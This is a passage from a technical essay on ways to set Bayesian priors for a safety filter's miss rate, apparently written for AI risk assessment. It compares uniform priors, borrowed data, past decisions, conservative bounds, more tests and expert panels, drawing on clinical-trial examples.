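| Number of tests | Misses that lead to different decisions | Chance of this, if the panel's prior is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tests, so always | 100% |
| 10 | 1 or 2 | 47% |
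| 40 | 6 | 7% |
| 400 | 60 | 1% |

An analyst can work this out before recruiting any experts, using a rough guess in place of the panel's prior. If the company is going to run 400 realistic tests anyway, it hardly needs a panel to estimate the filter's miss rate.

### What a vague prior assumes

A uniform prior still contains assumptions. Suppose again that each person makes up to three requests for a harmful answer, each with the same independent chance of success. A uniform prior on the chance per request implies that 75% of people will succeed, on average. The average would have been 50% if the analyst had put the uniform prior on the chance per person instead. Gill and Walker (2005), in *Elicited Priors for Bayesian Model Specifications in Political Science Research*, trace this complaint to early critics of Bayesian statistics, who objected that a uniform prior isn't a real absence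 of information and can distort results from small samples.

Jeffreys' prior doesn't depend on the scale, but it puts about 13% of its weight on miss probabilities below 1% or above 99%. That is why it gives such a low estimate after 40 clean tests.

In a model with coefficients, a vague prior can imply much stranger beliefs. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors, such as a normal distribution with an enormous spread. If an analyst gave the log-odds of a miss a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000, more than 99% of the prior's weight would fall on filters that miss almost nothing or almost everything.

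A vague prior is still the appropriate choice if nobody has relevant experience. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend one for a treatment that no clinician has used and suggest asking experts only about the familiar treatment it will be compared with. The same advice applies to a new kind of filter that nobody has attacked.

### Borrowing data from similar controls

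A previous version of the filter, or another company's filter, may already have test results. It is hard to decide how much weight to give those results when assessing the current filter.

Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, faced this problem when planning a trial of two drugs for children with polyarteritis nodosa, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. An earlier trial had given each drug to 70 patients, but they had a related disease and most were adults. Before showing 15 specialists its results, the organisers of the new trial asked them how remission rates in the two groups of patients were likely to compare. From their answers, the statisticians calculated that the earlier trial gave only as much information about the older drug's remission rate as 12 patients in the new trial would, and only as much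 about the difference between the drugs as nine patients on each. If the specialists had been very unsure how the groups compared, the earlier trial would have added almost no information.

A simpler method, called a power prior, counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one. Suppose version 3 of the filter missed 20 of 200 test requests. If the analyst counts each request as a tenth of a new one, the record becomes 2 misses and 18 catches, which gives the same Beta(2, 18) prior as the panel's. If version 4 then misses 8 of 40, the forecast is 16.7 harms a year. At full weight, the prior would be Beta(20, 180) and the forecast 11.7. Any weight above a fifth puts the forecast below the limit of 15, so the launch decision would depend on the weight the analyst chose.

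Borrowing still requires expert judgement, but only about one number, which outsiders can argue about. They can also check the 20 misses for themselves. If the panel has already seen the results for version 3, the analyst can't count them again.

### Inferring beliefs from past decisions

Experts also reveal what they believe through their decisions at work. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, tried to extract priors from 9,580 first hearings of the New York State parole board. They fitted a model to predict whether the board would refuse parole, using facts such as the prisoner's age, sentence and conviction. They then used the predicted chance of refusal as a prior for the chance that the prisoner would commit another crime after release. With this method, experts don't have to learn how to state probabilities, and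 their decisions have real consequences, unlike answers in an interview.

The model predicted about 79% of decisions correctly, but the board refused parole in 73% of cases, so always guessing "refused" would have been nearly as accurate. Changing only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity changed the prior. Falconer and colleagues point out that ethnicity might stand in for something else the data leave out, such as socioeconomic status, so an analyst can't assume that deleting it removes the bias.

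Some of the priors were extremely narrow. For a 29-year-old man convicted of driving under the influence, the method gave Beta(1181, 7.2), which puts the chance of reoffending at 99% and carries the weight of nearly 1,200 observations. Thousands of hearings can be used to estimate very precisely how the board treats such cases, but that doesn't establish that the board knows what this man will do. The article doesn't compare the priors with actual reoffending, although it suggests using known outcomes to correct them.

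A decision also depends on what is at stake. Suppose the AI service's staff can order a manual check of any request for $10, and a harmful answer costs $1,000. Sensible staff will order the check whenever they think the chance of harm is above 1%. If they order it for 30% of requests, they think each of those requests has more than a 1% chance of harm, not that 30% of requests will do harm. A log of these checks is more useful for learning which requests worry the staff than for estimating a miss rate.

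### Bounds from a partial belief

An expert may be willing to defend one statement about the filter but not a full probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose the expert will say only that there is an even chance that the filter misses 10% or less. The company wants to know whether it misses 15% or less, which keeps harms within 15 a year if the reviewers miss 20%. The filter then passes 40 tests without a miss. Many priors agree with the expert's statement, and the analyst looks for the one that makes the filter look worst after these tests. It puts half its weight at exactly 10%, the acceptable value that makes a clean run least likely, and the other half just above 15%, the unacceptable value that makes it most likely. For this prior, Bayes' rule gives

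probability of 15% or less = 0.5 × 0.90⁴⁰ / (0.5 × 0.90⁴⁰ + 0.5 × 0.85⁴⁰) = 0.91

The probability is therefore at least 91%, whatever the shape of the expert's full belief. The panel's prior and the uniform prior both give about 99.9%. The difference between 91% and 99.9% comes entirely from the shapes of those two priors, which the expert in this example was unwilling to vouch for.

A single miss reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, because the worst prior puts the good half at a miss probability of zero, which the miss rules out. To get a useful bound, the expert then has to add a second statement. If the expert is also sure that the filter misses at least 2%, the guaranteed probability after one miss in 40 is 86%. Each added statement makes the bound more useful but is another assumption that a sceptic can question.

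### What an elicitation costs

Hampson and colleagues' 15 specialists met for two days, which is 30 person-days of expert time before counting travel and the statisticians' work. SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts worked part-time for up to a month to cover one of nine risk models. Jiang and colleagues estimate two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the elicitation. They list four roles (problem owner, coordinator, facilitator and analyst), which two people can share.

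The format affects how much it costs to consult experts. In-person workshops hold experts' attention but may require flights and hotels, while email is cheap but experts engage less. Jiang and colleagues prefer live video meetings. Lan, Plint and colleagues (2022) used that format in *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* to help set the size of an international trial of treatments for infants with bronchiolitis. According to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, individual interviews generally take organisers more time than group sessions but cost less.

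Suppose a panel for the AI service takes 30 working days in total, at $1,000 a day, to judge ten quantities. Each prior then costs $3,000. If a tester on the same pay can write, run and check 20 requests a day, each filter test costs $50, so $3,000 pays for 60 tests. The panel's prior for the filter carries only as much weight as 20 tests, so on these figures the company should test the filter instead.

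It makes sense to ask experts about the reviewers, because the reviewers are expensive to test. Only about one harmful request in ten gets past the filter, so each test of the reviewers takes about ten filter tests, which cost $500. The panel's prior for the reviewers, Beta(5, 20), has the weight of 25 reviewer tests, which would cost $12,500.

The comparison favours experts even more for rare diseases. Before the specialists saw the earlier trial, their prior for the difference between the two drugs carried as much weight as data from 39 patients on each drug. Recruiting those 78 patients would have taken more than five years at the expected rate of 14 a year.

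But a prior's weight measures how sure the experts are, not how much they know, so overconfidence makes a panel seem more valuable than it is. Hampson and colleagues told the specialists how many patients' data their prior was equivalent to, and this persuaded the group to moderate it. Weights are also harder to define outside simple models. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) found that established methods of calculating them could give surprisingly different answers. The paper proposed a measure that passes a basic test: after N new observations, the expected weight should equal the prior's weight plus N.

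A company that can't afford a full panel can use a semi-formal procedure instead of an unstructured guess. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* lists minimum requirements for such a procedure, including an unambiguous question, a suitable group of experts, basic training in probability and time to read the evidence.

Tests have limits that money can't remove. Falconer and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know whether its new security system will fail. A real breach would give the company only one observation, and it would then change the system, so the old prior might no longer apply. Testers also can't sample next year's attackers.

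### Whether elicited priors give better results

The trial of the two drugs shows how a result can depend mostly on the prior when a trial has few patients. A conventional trial would have needed 383 to 513 patients on each drug. The organisers planned for 40 in total and recruited 11. Four of the six patients on the newer drug went into remission, as did four of the five on the older one. *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide* (2021) combines these results with the specialists' prior and gives remission rates of 71% for the newer drug and 75% for the older one. The prior's most likely values were 71% and 74%.

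The published estimates are therefore largely the specialists' opinion from before the trial, updated with the earlier trial's data. They may be the best guide available to doctors, but they don't test the specialists' judgement. Hampson and colleagues call their approach a last resort and warn that a small Bayesian trial can't give the confidence of a large conventional one. They also calculated the effect of specialists being too hopeful. If the true remission rate were 60% on the newer drug and 70% on the older one, their example decision rule would still accept the newer drug 29% of the time, even with all 40 patients.

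A strong enough prior can make testing seem unnecessary. *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* gives an intentionally extreme example in which the prior alone puts a 92% probability on a new treatment being not unacceptably worse than the old one. A rule that requires 90% would then need no patients. The same could happen with the filter. The panel's priors give about an 80% chance that harms stay below 15 a year, so a company that required only 75% could launch without any testing. It would be safer to fix a minimum number of tests in advance and also report the forecast from a vague prior.

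There is little direct evidence that elicited priors improve predictions. Mikkola and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated their practical value in a highly visible application. Simulations are easier to run than realistic trials, but researchers have to assume how good the simulated experts are. In *Prediction models for clustered data with informative priors for the random effects*, the simulated experts always pick a range that contains the true value, so the results can show at most how much correct judgements help. Such comparisons also depend on which uninformative prior is used. When Capstick and colleagues tried a second, more spread-out uninformative prior, it did better than their first on three of six tasks, although the language model's priors still beat both on those three.

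A company can make its own comparison by checking how much probability each prior assigned to the test result. The uniform prior assigns 2.4% to each of the 41 possible counts of misses in 40 tests. The panel's prior assigned 4.2% to the eight misses that occurred, so it predicted the result better, even though the filter did worse than the panel expected. If the filter had missed 16, the uniform prior would have done much better, because the panel's prior assigned only 0.2% to that result. One result proves little, but a company that records these probabilities for every control will eventually learn whether its panels are worth paying for.

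### Does a probability claim too much?

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask for a probability at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a CSET brief, illustrates the objection with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But the evidence guarantees only one star, so your Belief, which measures the evidence for a claim, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against the claim, is 4/6. The gap between the two is your ignorance about the three unseen sides.

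An expert's forecast of 25% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. It could mean 25% certainty that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certainty that it won't. It could also mean 0.1% certainty that it will and 0.3% certainty that it won't, which is the same ratio, with ignorance making up the remaining 99.6%. Lohn argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI catastrophes, and that policymakers should therefore also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

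G. L. S. Shackle made an older version of the objection. As EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) explains, he pointed out that probabilities that add up to one imply that someone has thought of every possibility. An event tree for the filter has no branch for an attack that nobody has imagined. The analyst can add a branch called "something else", but will have very little basis for its probability.

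Using a distribution for the miss probability already addresses part of Lohn's objection, because it shows how uncertain the analyst is. Beta(2, 18) and Beta(200, 1800) both give the next harmful request a 10% chance of getting past the filter, but the second is far narrower, and 40 tests would hardly change it. Lohn accepts that distributions improve on single numbers but objects that they impose a shape the evidence rarely justifies. An analyst who shares that concern can use the conservative bound, which assumes no shape.

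Belief and Plausibility have their own problem, which is that nobody agrees on how to combine them. Lohn works through two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe:

| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
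| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule spreads the conflict between the experts over the other outcomes in proportion, while Yager's rule assigns it to ignorance. The rules can therefore give different results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities. He says his main aim is clearer communication.

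Using words instead of numerical probabilities would be worse. EPA describes an exercise in which members of a scientific committee said what they meant by "likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for "not likely".

Probabilities are the better choice for the filter, because the company can test them and the risk model takes them as inputs. Lohn's two questions are still worth adding to the elicitation record. They are most useful for one-off events, such as the publication of a new way to get past the filter, where an expert's "5%" might be based on years of monitoring or on no evidence.

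### Choosing a method

The right way to set the prior depends on how many tests are available, how realistic they are and whether a different prior would change the decision. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) advise stating explicitly what an elicitation contributes to a decision, so that people can collect more data where appropriate. The same advice applies to the other methods below.

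| Method | Cost and time | Main way it misleads | Ease of checking | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform or Jeffreys' prior | Minutes | Gives weight to implausible values; may be too hopeful after a clean run | Very easy | There are hundreds of realistic tests, or nobody has relevant experience |
| Discounted data from a similar control | Days, if the data exist | Too small a discount | Easy for the data, harder for the discount | An earlier version or close relative has a good test record |
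| Past decisions | Weeks of analysis | Confuses caution with belief; may be far too narrow | Easy to rerun, hard to interpret | There is a large log of decisions, with some outcomes to check against |
| Conservative bound | A few hours | Becomes weak once there are misses | Easy, since it rests on one or two statements | The claim has to convince a sceptic and tests show almost no misses |
| More tests | $50 per filter test in the example | The tests may not resemble real use | Easy | Tests are cheap and realistic |
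| Expert panel | About one to five months | Overconfidence and shared errors | Hard without a full record | Tests are expensive or unrealistic, experts have seen similar controls fail, and the prior could change the decision |
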